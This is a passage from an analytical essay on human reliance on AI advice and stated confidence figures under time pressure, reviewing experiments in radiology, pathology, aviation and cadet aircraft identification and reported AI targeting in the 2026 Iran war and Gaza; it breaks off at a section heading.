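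Agarwal and colleagues identify two errors. *Automation neglect* is giving the AI's evidence too little weight relative to one's own. *Signal dependence neglect* is treating the AI's estimate as independent of one's own evidence, although both come partly from the same source, in this case an X-ray. The researchers prove that automation neglect alone would only shrink the benefit of AI advice, while signal dependence neglect can make the advice harmful.

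The flood example shows how. Suppose that half of all repairs hold. The controller has inspected the bank and puts this repair's chance at 0.80, or odds of 4 to 1. The AI, which has worked largely from the same evidence, puts it at 0.60, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If the two are equally good judges, the rule in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) gives

combined odds = (4 × 1.5)^(1/(1 + λ))

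where λ measures how far their evidence overlaps, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for complete overlap. The repair is better than the relief gate only if its chance of holding is above 0.806.

| What the controller does with the AI's 0.60 | Resulting chance | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0.80 | Gate |
| Treats it as separate evidence | 0.86 | Repair |
| Treats it as separate evidence but gives it half weight | 0.83 | Repair |
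| Combines it correctly, with λ at 0.5 | 0.77 | Gate |

An estimate of 0.60 is above the usual 0.50, so a controller who treats it as separate evidence becomes more confident in the repair. But the AI's estimate draws on much of the same evidence and is lower than the controller's own, which suggests that the controller read too much into that evidence and should become less confident. Here the AI's figure turns a right choice into a wrong one, although nothing is wrong with the figure. Giving it half weight reduces the error but does not remove it.

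How much overlap does it take before advice does more harm than good? *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives the expected loss of a person who overlooks the overlap:

expected loss = 1/T + 2λτ_A/T²

Here T is the total amount of information from prior knowledge, the person's own evidence and the AI's evidence, and τ_A is the AI's share. If each source contributes one unit, a person without AI has an expected loss of 1/2. With AI advice, the loss is 1/3 when the AI's evidence doesn't overlap with the person's own and 5/9 when it overlaps completely. If the overlap exceeds 0.75, the person would do better without the AI.

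*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found automation neglect among people who weren't radiologists, when the AI gave a qualitative recommendation rather than a precise probability. For radiology, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that either the AI or the radiologist should decide most cases alone, depending on the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would go to radiologists with AI help, so training might change that division.

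### The reader's own confidence

A person's confidence before seeing the advice strongly affects whether they take it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments. In the first, 27 master's students solved up to 16 RAVEN puzzles, in which the solver finds the missing panel in a pattern of shapes. They gave an answer, rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5, and then saw the AI's answer. The two answers differed in 206 cases. In those cases, students switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they had rated their confidence at 1 and 35.9% of the time when they had rated it at 5. Each extra point of confidence lowered the odds of switching by about 42%.

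Sensible people would do this if their confidence were accurate. The experiment can't show whether the students were sensible, because it is good to refuse advice that is wrong. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, but the published percentages imply that it was right in only about half of the disagreements. The analysis was also exploratory, and the sample was small. Because the screen showed no confidence figure for individual answers, the experiment can't show how a student with a confidence of 5 would have reacted to an AI answer with a stated confidence of 95%.

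Working with AI may also distort the confidence people base this choice on. *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration* reports an experiment on diagnostic decisions in which people's confidence matched their accuracy best when they had no help. Those who left the judgement to the AI became overconfident, while those who also relied on it to remember the information became underconfident. If the same happens with a system that proposes actions, a controller who has used it for months may be worse at judging when to overrule it than one who is new to it.

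### The same advice with and without the number

Unlike the experiments described so far, *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge* (Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues, 2023) isolates what the number adds. In the study, 201 people had to identify plants and animals in 32 photos. Everyone saw the AI's suggestions ranked from best to worst, and about half also saw a probability and a coloured bar beside each suggestion.

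| | Alone, before AI | Ranked list | Ranked list with probabilities | AI's first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All photos | 36% | 52% | 57% | 59% |
| Plants | 27% | 46% | 53% | 58% |
| Animals | 48% | 59% | 63% | 62% |

The "alone" column covers both groups. Most of the improvement came from the list. The probabilities added about five points without making people measurably more confident, which is reassuring for anyone who worries that numbers create false certainty. But a participant who always picked the AI's first suggestion would have done slightly better overall than the average person who saw the probabilities.

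The other two experiments by Cohen and colleagues found no measurable benefit from showing the AI's probabilities. In one, 100 students solved RAVEN puzzles in five groups of 20, and the AI was right on six puzzles out of ten. Students who saw its probabilities got 60.5% right, the highest score of any group, but chance could easily explain the differences between the groups with AI help. In the other, 80 students answered law-school admission questions. Students who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right, compared with 47.0% for those who also saw its probabilities. A short written explanation from the AI raised the score to 72.5%, well above the 60% the AI scored alone.

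The quality of the numbers may explain part of the difference. The law-school probabilities came from asking ChatGPT-5 how confident it was, and it often gave very high figures for wrong answers, so no one could use them to tell good advice from bad. The RAVEN probabilities did contain useful information. Cohen and colleagues tested a simple rule on the same students' answers, accepting the AI's choice whenever its top probability was more than ten points above the second and keeping the student's answer otherwise. This would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. The rule was never tried on a separate group, but the result suggests that the students had useful probabilities and used them poorly. They also rated the probabilities as clearer than the explanations, so users may like a display without using it well.

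With only 20 students in each group, these experiments could have missed an effect as small as the five points in the photo study. The RAVEN groups also didn't all see the same AI model.

### From answers to actions

Experiments on risky actions are much rarer. In *Knowing When to Pass*, Elder, Canfield and colleagues (2024) had people decide whether to bet that their team would win a series of basketball games, and paid them according to the results. Some had a highly reliable AI adviser, some a less reliable one and some none. The advice improved performance, although people undervalued it. Participants with the more reliable AI were more likely to follow its advice not to bet, but no more likely to follow its advice to bet. The pay rewarded risk-taking, so people may have been ready to bet anyway, which would make the AI most useful when it advised against betting.

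If this applies to emergencies, a low stated chance of success may change more decisions than a high one, at least among people already inclined to act. But Elder and colleagues did not test this directly, because they varied how reliable the AI was across games, not a stated chance of winning each bet.

Advice about which action to take can also affect later decisions. Knowledge at Wharton describes an experiment in which an AI either told players which move to make or only signalled that a moment needed careful thought. The recommended moves improved the immediate decision more, but players who received them put in less effort and were less prepared for what came next. The signals also improved later moves. A flood controller makes a series of connected decisions too, and a system that tells them to open the gate may leave them less ready to respond when the water moves somewhere else.

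People tend to follow high confidence figures and dismiss low ones, and they will probably do the same when the figures describe actions instead of answers. This habit is roughly right for answers. If a photo shows either seepage or a channel through the bank, a confidence of 0.40 in seepage means that the channel is more likely. But the habit can be badly wrong for actions, because a low chance of success for one plan doesn't make any other plan more likely to work. A rescue with a 0.40 chance of success may be the best plan available, and a person who treats 0.40 as weak advice could reject that rescue for a plan of their own with a true chance of 0.25.

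The radiology experiment is closer to this problem than the puzzles are, because a missed disease and a false alarm do different amounts of harm. In the model that Agarwal and colleagues use, a doctor should treat a disease as present when the odds in favour of it exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a missed case. If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is a probability of 0.10, which is a break-even probability like the controller's. But the radiologist's decision doesn't affect whether the disease is present, and a second specialist can look at the same X-ray later. Nobody can check whether the option the controller rejected would have worked. And unlike the players in the betting game, the controller can't reliably recognise a bad prediction from a single failure.

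## What time pressure changes

A deadline could push people towards AI advice or away from it. Checking advice takes time, so someone in a hurry may accept what the system proposes. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) summarise research finding that stress also narrows attention. They expected AI advice to work as an *anchor*, a first answer that people then adjust towards their own view, and people under time pressure tend to stop adjusting too early.

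Reading advice takes time. A flood controller may form a first judgement within seconds, but comparing three AI-generated options by their chances of success and their losses takes much longer. If the deadline is short enough, the controller may act before looking at the options.

Relying more on advice under time pressure isn't necessarily a mistake. The average loss that a check prevents is

value of a check = chance that the advice is wrong × chance that the check reveals it × loss from following it

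Suppose the flood system's advice is wrong 30% of the time, following wrong advice causes a loss of 20 units, and a one-minute check reveals half the errors. The check prevents a loss of 0.3 × 0.5 × 20, or 3 units, on average. Checking is worthwhile if the rising river adds 2 units of loss for each minute of delay, but if it adds 4, the controller should act at once.

An accurate confidence figure could be especially useful under time pressure because it shows which advice to check. If each minute of delay loses 2 units, advice with a confidence of 0.95 isn't worth checking, since the check saves only 0.5 units. Advice with a confidence of 0.60 is worth checking, since the check saves 4. People can't use a stated chance of success in this way, because whether 0.71 is good enough depends on the alternatives.

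### Recognising a workable action

Experienced people often act quickly without comparing options. The psychologist Gary Klein studied how they decide in life-and-death situations with little time. In the process he described, an expert recognises the type of situation and thinks of an action based on past experience. The expert then quickly imagines carrying it out, fixes any problem that comes to mind, and goes ahead if the action seems workable. *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993) brought together models and methods from this field, called *naturalistic decision making*.

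For example, an experienced controller sees muddy water at the foot of the embankment and recognises it as a sign that water is cutting a channel through the embankment. The controller thinks of opening the relief gate, imagines the crew driving there, remembers that the lower road floods early, and sends them by the upper one. The controller doesn't compare opening the gate with other actions.

A ranked list of probabilities fits this process badly because it helps with comparing options, a step the expert skips. A probability could still help at times. If the system is 0.92 confident that the wet patch is harmless seepage, the controller has reason to question their own reading of the situation. A low chance of success for the gate could prompt them to look again for a problem they missed when they imagined using it. After the crew has set off, a falling probability could be a reason to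 change course. The most useful figure would probably be the one for the action the controller already has in mind, which may not be on the system's list.

Quick recognition can also be wrong. Rosbach and colleagues cite Klein and Daniel Kahneman's warning that mental shortcuts and biases often shape even experts' intuition. A controller who has never seen a flood of this size has little relevant experience and may have more reason to use the system's estimate, although the system may lack comparable cases too.

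### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

The tumour-cell experiment by Rosbach and colleagues gives the most detailed evidence on trained people. Of its 28 experts, 25 were pathologists and 15 had more than 15 years of experience. They judged 20 images alone and later with AI, with a ten-second countdown on half the images each time. The AI, a working cell detector, was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. Its figures were estimates of what was in the tissue, so 40% was not a confidence level or a chance of success.

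The table shows the experts' average error in percentage points.

| | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| With AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |

The improvement with AI was statistically clear. The countdown increased error by 1.7 points without AI and by 0.5 points with it. This suggests that AI made up for some of the lost time, but the difference between the two increases could be due to chance.

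To measure reliance, the researchers compared each final estimate with the AI's estimate and with the expert's first estimate from two weeks earlier:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − first| + |final − AI|)

Reliance is scored as 0 if an expert keeps their first estimate and 1 if they adopt the AI's. An expert who first said 20%, saw an AI estimate of 40% and settled on 30% would score 0.5. Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a difference that chance would produce less than 2% of the time.

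People who rely more on AI when they are rushed may be responding correctly to their own loss of accuracy. If two estimates have independent errors, the best weight for the AI's estimate is h² / (h² + a²), where h is the person's typical error and a is the AI's. The countdown raised the experts' unaided error from 13.55 to 15.29 points. If 0.48 was the right weight without a time limit, and the AI was equally accurate on both sets of images, the right weight under the countdown was 0.54. This closely matches the observed increase, but the match is partly luck, because nobody knows whether 0.48 was right and the errors were probably not independent.

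The reliance measure also ignores the direction of a change, so an expert who moved from 20% to 10% after seeing an AI estimate of 40% would score 0.25 despite moving away from the advice. An expert's estimates of the same image can differ after two weeks for reasons unrelated to AI. Rosbach and colleagues had no group that repeated the task without AI, so they couldn't measure how much of the change was ordinary variation.

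This problem also affects the automation bias rate of about 7%. The researchers counted a judgement as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells for a certain genetic test. In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted judgements, experts moved their estimate across 25% to agree with the AI. They corrected a mistake in 29 cases and abandoned a correct judgement in 38, or about 7% of the 560. Earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%. So although AI reduced the average error, these changes introduced slightly more mistakes than they corrected, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

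The countdown did not make these harmful switches more common, with 19 in each condition. Their average error rose from 19.4 to 27.8 points under the countdown, but with so few cases and such widely scattered errors, a gap that large would arise by chance roughly one time in five. The count excludes cases in which the AI repeated a mistake the expert had already made, which the team studied separately in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2025).

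Experience mattered about as much as the countdown. Reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-step experience scale, such as from 5–10 years to 10–15. The experts were more confident with AI than without it (3.64 versus 3.30 out of 5), and they relied on it more for judgements they were more confident about. Confidence while using the system is therefore a poor sign of independent judgement.

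### Whether the advice comes first

Swaroop and colleagues found a larger increase in reliance on a different kind of task. Online participants played doctors and worked through a set of logical rules to choose a medicine for each sick alien. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an effective but second-best one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. Over-reliance was the share of second-best and wrong recommendations that participants adopted.

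In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Some saw timers, including a 60-second countdown for each patient. They could overrun this countdown. The best choice earned one point and the second-best earned half a point.

| | Over-reliance: no timer / timer | Seconds per patient: no timer / timer | Average score: no timer / timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 86 / 44 | 0.66 / 0.51 |
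| AI advice first | 0.41 / 0.59 | 76 / 41 | 0.77 / 0.74 |
| Own answer first, then AI advice | 0.36 / 0.44 | 79 / 55 | 0.79 / 0.76 |

The timers clearly increased over-reliance when the advice came first. The increase was smaller and less certain when people had to answer before seeing the advice. Yet the people who over-relied most got the most done. At these average speeds, someone with a timer who saw the advice first would treat about 29 patients in 20 minutes and score about 22 points, compared with 17 for someone who answered first and 14 for someone without AI. Accepting imperfect advice can be worthwhile when many patients are waiting, but a controller with a single decision to make gains much less from finishing early.

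Some of this over-reliance also resembles how Klein's experts decide, which is to take the first workable option. Participants could easily confirm that a second-best medicine worked, but finding the best one took more effort. Someone who decides this way will often take the second-best medicine, which Swaroop and colleagues count as over-reliance.

Their other experiment, with 159 people, alternated five-minute blocks with and without timers. Over-reliance on advice that came first rose only from 0.51 to 0.56, which could be due to chance. But people who had worked with timers kept their faster approach after the timers disappeared, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. Habits from rushed work may also carry over to decisions that people have plenty of time to make.

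Rastogi and colleagues (2022) found a similar effect when people predicted students' performance with AI help. Participants with more time were better able to move away from the AI's prediction and use their own knowledge.

*How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) provides the clearest evidence that time pressure can reduce reliance on AI. Participants answered first, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final decision. They were more likely to follow the AI when they had more time for the final decision. According to Swaroop and colleagues, cutting the time before the first answer had no consistent effect. Participants generally kept their first answers.

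The order of the steps can explain much of this disagreement. When advice comes first, a deadline leaves people less time to form their own view, and copying the advice is the quickest response. If they answer before seeing the advice, a deadline on the final step leaves less time to reconsider, so the quickest response is to keep the first answer. The pathologists fit the first pattern because the AI's figure was on screen during their ten seconds. The aliens' doctors who answered first fit the second pattern less well, because they still relied slightly more on the AI when timed. They had 60 seconds for the first answer and another 20 to revise it, so both steps were under pressure.

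Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, tested advice given before or after people inspected X-ray images of luggage. Participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds per image and worked alone, with a highly reliable aid, or with a less reliable one. When the advice came before their own inspection, the shorter limit reduced performance with or without the aid. When it came afterwards, the shorter limit reduced performance only for those who worked alone. In most conditions, people with the aid did worse than the aid would have done alone. Rosbach and colleagues cite this research as an example of reduced reliance under time pressure, but these results concern performance, which can fall because people follow too much bad advice or because they reject too much good advice.

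Asking for a person's own answer first can also take longer. In the main alien experiment, it added three seconds per patient without timers but 14 seconds with them, because the timers sped up people who saw the advice first much more than those who answered first. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders for reading medical X-rays and found that participants spent about as long with either. Under time pressure, the extra time may mainly benefit people who tend to over-rely on the advice. In Swaroop and colleagues' exploratory analysis, answering first raised these participants' accuracy on hard questions from 55% to 70%, while other participants did about as well with either order.

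Differences in how long it takes to check may explain some of the remaining differences. A participant could check an alien's medicine completely, but this took most of a minute, so a timer made the check much harder to finish. Counting the cells in an image would be more accurate than judging by eye, but pathologists rarely have time to count even in routine work, so the countdown took away less opportunity to check. If so, deadlines should increase reliance most where a check is possible but slow. None of these experiments varied checking time on its own, so this is only a conjecture.

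These results suggest that the effect of a list of options on the flood controller could depend on when it appears. The top option may anchor the controller's judgment if the list is on the screen before the controller has looked at the river, but the list may change nothing if it arrives after the controller has chosen, with 20 seconds left.

### Pilots in simulated icing

Two flight-simulator studies come closer to the controller's situation because trained people had to act quickly on uncertain advice. Ice on an aircraft's wings or tail can cause a stall, a sudden loss of lift. The two kinds of stall need nearly opposite responses: the pilot lowers the nose for a wing stall and pulls it up for a tail stall. The right action should be fairly obvious once pilots know which problem they have, but finding out is difficult. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues,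 2002) describes a survey of 386 regional airline pilots in which 93% said they relied mainly on visual checks for ice, although pilots can't see the tail from the cockpit.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, randomly assigned 27 commercial pilots to three groups of nine. One group had no aid, one had a status display that showed where the ice was, and one had a command display that recommended a response. Each pilot flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator, eight with wing ice, eight with tail ice and four with no ice. The aids were right 70% of the time.

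Bragg and colleagues, whose co-authors include Sarter, give these stall rates:

| Information from the aid | Approaches with a stall |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Accurate | 18% |
| Inaccurate | 89% |

Accurate information lowered the stall rate from 30% with no aid to 18%, but inaccurate information raised it to 89%. If the aid is right in a share r of cases, the overall stall rate is 0.18r + 0.89(1 − r). At r = 0.70 that comes to 39%, worse than having no aid. The aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to match the rate without it. Bragg and colleagues don't specify whether the rates cover one display or both, so the 83% is only a rough guide. Even so, an aid that is right much more often than it is wrong can leave people worse off, because a pilot who responds to the wrong kind of ice makes the problem worse.

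*Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) describes an air traffic control task that showed the same pattern as icing. Compared with working without help, people were more accurate when the aid was right and made more errors when it was wrong.

Wrong information was especially harmful when it came from the command display and when the icing condition was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the safer choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues make an exception for emergencies such as a stall, where a pilot must respond immediately and a command display may be preferable even if it leads to some wrong actions. A system that ranks flood options is closer to the command display, since it presents actions instead of describing the bank's condition. Sarter and Schroeder's pilots always faced time pressure, so the experiment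 can't show whether they would have caught more of the wrong advice with more time.

The other study, McGuirl and Sarter's *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006), tested a confidence display. Two groups of 15 instructor pilots flew 28 simulated approaches each with an icing aid. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other also saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence in its own performance, including how that confidence had changed over time.

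The pilots with updated confidence had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work. The first response to an uncertain diagnosis will sometimes be wrong, and a pilot who reverses it soon enough may still avoid a stall. A single number shown before the decision might not have had this effect. However, the study had no group without the aid, so it shows that the confidence display helped pilots use the aid better, but not that the aid itself helped them.

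This result is more encouraging than those of most experiments on confidence in answers. The icing task may have suited confidence figures unusually well. The problem had two main explanations, so doubt about one gave the pilot reason to consider the other. The pilot could also quickly see from the aircraft's behaviour whether the response was working, while a controller may wait hours to find out whether a repair holds. The display showed only the AI's confidence, not the chance of recovering the aircraft, which also depends on its height and speed and on how quickly the pilot reacts.

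### Deadlines, workload and stakes

Time pressure can come from a short deadline or a heavy workload, and emergencies add high stakes. Studies often treat time pressure as a single condition, but these three factors can affect reliance in different ways. A short deadline limits how much a check can reveal. Under a heavy workload, each minute of checking does more harm because other decisions are waiting. High stakes increase the loss that a check can prevent. In the earlier flood example, a check saved 3 units when wrong advice caused a loss of 20. If wrong advice causes a loss of 100, the same check saves 15 and is worth doing even when a minute's delay causes a loss of 4. A careful person should therefore check less under a tighter deadline or a heavier workload, and more when the stakes are higher.

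Rosbach and colleagues mainly tested short deadlines. They point out that time pressure in hospitals usually comes from the number of specimens, not a countdown on each one, so their results may not apply to a busy laboratory. An experiment at West Point, the US military academy, also used short deadlines. Swaroop and colleagues combined a deadline with a workload by giving participants a timer for each patient and asking them to treat as many patients as possible, so it is unclear from their results which of the two led people to copy the AI. A controller watching one weak embankment faces only a deadline, but one responsible for ten may gain time to think about the tenth by quickly accepting good advice on the other nine.

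None of these experiments put anyone in real danger. The best performer in each group of people playing doctor to aliens won three dollars, the pathologists' estimates affected no patient, and the stalls happened in a simulator. Real stakes could make people more careful, but they could also make them perform worse. Swaroop and colleagues cite research by Byrne and colleagues in which people who scored high on neuroticism or agreeableness did much worse under either time pressure or social pressure. In their own data, personality predicted over-reliance only weakly, and the link was not statistically certain. People's behaviour in the first ten minutes predicted their behaviour in the next ten much better, so realistic exercises may be better than a questionnaire at identifying controllers who will accept whichever option is ranked first.

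## Evidence from military command and acute medicine

Soldiers and hospital doctors already use AI systems that flag, rank or recommend, and they often have only minutes or seconds to respond. Armed forces publish little about how accurate their systems are, so the best evidence on soldiers comes from an experiment with trainee officers. Hospitals can check which patients became seriously ill, so researchers know much more about hospital systems.

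### Cadets with ten seconds per aircraft

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues asked 236 West Point cadets to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own military or an enemy's. The cadets could tell from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five untimed practice pictures, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten more. In most trials they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

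The comparison group was 702 people from an earlier survey in nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education. The main results cover AI advice on the easier pictures, where a careful person could check whether the advice was right.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
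| Adjusted rate of following wrong advice, when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9% and 9.0% appear to be shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. The advice should have been wrong in about half of those trials, which is 258 for the cadets and 796 for the public. On that basis, the cadets followed wrong advice 7.8% of the time and the public 18.0%.

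Adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and people's background in AI and attitudes to it made little difference to the rates. The adjusted rates are about twice as high as the raw rates because the statistical model includes only trials with wrong advice (870 of them). The cadets' advantage is statistically clear, although it rests on only 20 errors.

The figure of about 45% for rejecting correct advice is misleading. If 258 of the cadets' trials had correct advice, they kept their first answer in 229 of them (89%), and these were counted as "rejections". But the cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, so the AI was probably confirming their first answer in most of these trials. If they did equally well under time pressure, correct advice contradicted them only about 59 times, far fewer than the 229 "rejections". These counts can't support Kahn and colleagues' conclusion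 that both groups were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues do acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

### A description instead of a probability

The advice came without a probability. Participants read that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" on such aircraft, or that it was still being tested and trained. Cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of trials with the well-tested adviser and 4.6% with the other, counting AI and human advisers together. The public hardly distinguished between them, at 11.7% and 11.4%. (The paper's summary tables give higher overall switching rates than its text, 14% against 6.5% for the cadets, without explaining why.)

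Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Listening more to a well-tested system is sensible, but in this experiment both kinds of adviser were equally likely to be right, so following the description could not improve anyone's accuracy. A person told only of "extensive testing" also doesn't know whether the system is right 71% or 99% of the time, or its level of confidence about the aircraft on the screen.

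The cadets were also much better at the task. The public got only 52% of the practice pictures right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The statistical model allows for practice scores, but five pictures are a crude test of skill. The experiment also can't separate the effect of military training from that of time, because the public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become widely known. Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap doesn't matter because recognising aircraft requires no knowledge of technology, but people's expectations of AI may have changed in that time.

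These cadets were also in a very different position from a commander choosing a plan. They were students on an introductory course who received a little extra credit for taking part, and 236 of the 529 invited completed the survey. They identified an aircraft without having to weigh the consequences of shooting at it.

The public data come from a larger study of 9,000 adults, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in a journal in 2024). In that study, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched their answers after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with somewhat more and fell to 16% among those with the most. The researchers suggest that people who know a little about AI overestimate their understanding of it. Kahn and colleagues place the cadets further along this curve than the young people in the public sample,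 because the cadets averaged 0.41 on an index of AI background and the young people averaged 0.25.

Because half the advice was correct, the curve shows how often people switched but not how often they were wrong to do so. The description of the adviser had a small effect here too, adding about 1.7 percentage points to switching after AI advice. The harder rounds added about 3.5 points, but they both hid features and changed the time limit, so the study can't show how much of the increase came from time pressure.

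### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They used the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining satellite images, drone video, radar data and other intelligence on one map.

Officials have described in general terms what Maven does. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of US forces in the region, who wrote that AI tools can do in seconds work that used to take hours or days, and that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference that Maven identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and generates courses of action.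 A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that Maven can draft potential courses of action.

Outside analysts and journalists give more detail about the rankings. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, draws on public demonstrations and unpublished Palantir documents. It describes an algorithm that proposes and ranks aircraft or other assets for a strike, and a screen where the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude model, used inside Maven, ranked targets by strategic importance. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* reports that Maven also attaches confidence scores to the objects it detects and recommends ranked courses of action.

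None of these accounts describes an option shown with a stated chance of success. The only similar number they mention is the confidence score for a detected object, which measures AI confidence rather than an option's chance of success. Classified versions of the software may show more, but the public record of the war contains no evidence on how commanders respond to stated chances of success.

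An estimate of a strike's chance of success would also have to combine the chance of identifying the target correctly with the chance of destroying it. Military Times, citing Defense Department data, reports that Maven identifies objects correctly roughly 60% of the time. If nobody corrected the errors, and a missile had a 0.95 chance of destroying whatever was at the aim point, the chance of destroying the intended kind of target would be 0.60 × 0.95, or 0.57. A screen that showed only the 0.95 would badly overstate the strike's chance of success.

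### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. American intelligence still listed the school as a military site, although a wall had separated it from the compound for about a decade.

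The missiles apparently hit the points planners had chosen, so a system that gave the strike a 0.95 chance of hitting its aim point would have predicted well, even though the decision to strike was terrible. A stated chance of success is of little use to a commander unless the definition of success covers whether the target is the right one and whether civilians are there.

The role of AI in the error remains disputed. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and blamed human error. Former military officials told the news site Semafor much the same. By September, officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry were telling reporters that the error resulted from outdated intelligence, a rushed schedule for finalising targets, cuts to the staff who protect civilians, and too much reliance on AI.

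Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, citing a Bloomberg investigation, reports that some military staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. If so, this was an error of omission. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. It adds that the reporting does not establish that AI independently chose the school.

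Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and there is no evidence, it says, that its software was at fault. A source told Bloomberg that the company later built tools to re-check the intelligence behind targets. The Pentagon had not released its inquiry when these reports appeared, and the officials who described it were anonymous. The Hindustan Times and The New Indian Express both rely on Bloomberg, and the Los Angeles Times gives the same account, so the three articles aren't independent confirmation.

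Outside critics worry mainly about speed. One thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. In earlier exercises, Maven allowed about 20 people to do targeting work that had taken about 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. If 20 people split 1,000 targets equally and worked all 24 hours, they would have about 29 minutes for each target. A system can therefore leave a person in charge of every decision with little time to make each one. The actual time per target was different, because planners had chosen targets beforehand, and the number of reviewers isn't public.

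Klare, writing for the Arms Control Association, an advocacy group, quotes a researcher who fears that human approval could become a formality. In *Maven's dawn*, published by the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. Civilian harm rose when the technology arrived, but the timing alone doesn't show that the technology caused the increase. In O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, says the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that they don't address whether striking more targets faster brings victory. Even a perfectly calibrated chance of destroying each target wouldn't answer that question.

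### The dispute over Lavender

Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza, comes closer to stating odds because its users reportedly worked with a score. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine that Lavender rated people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. By his account, the army approved its use after a sample check found it about 90% accurate, and some officers then spent around 20 seconds on each person. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently.

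Kahn and colleagues think the claim about seconds-long reviews is probably incorrect. Citing later Washington Post reporting, they say that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted, which were part of Israel's rules of engagement. A commentator in GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* combines both explanations, saying that operators accepted recommendations fairly uncritically after the military had run tests and decided it could accept the margin of error.

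The dispute mixes up how much error commanders accepted and how carefully operators checked each case. Operators can rush their reviews even when commanders have set a high enough threshold, so evidence about one doesn't settle the other. The difference matters for assigning responsibility. An operator who approves everyone above an official threshold may be following orders, and training that operator to be more sceptical would do little good. Kahn and colleagues make a similar point about procedures that require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants.

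A list made with a threshold also doesn't show how much risk was accepted. Suppose a score is well calibrated and commanders lower the cut-off from 0.90 to 0.70. Between 10% and 30% of the people this adds to the list would not be militants, yet in a targeting cell's records everyone added would look the same as someone with a score of 0.99. As in Iran, the score concerned only who someone was, and did not give the chance that a strike would achieve anything or the number of bystanders it would kill.

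### A false missile and a climbing airliner

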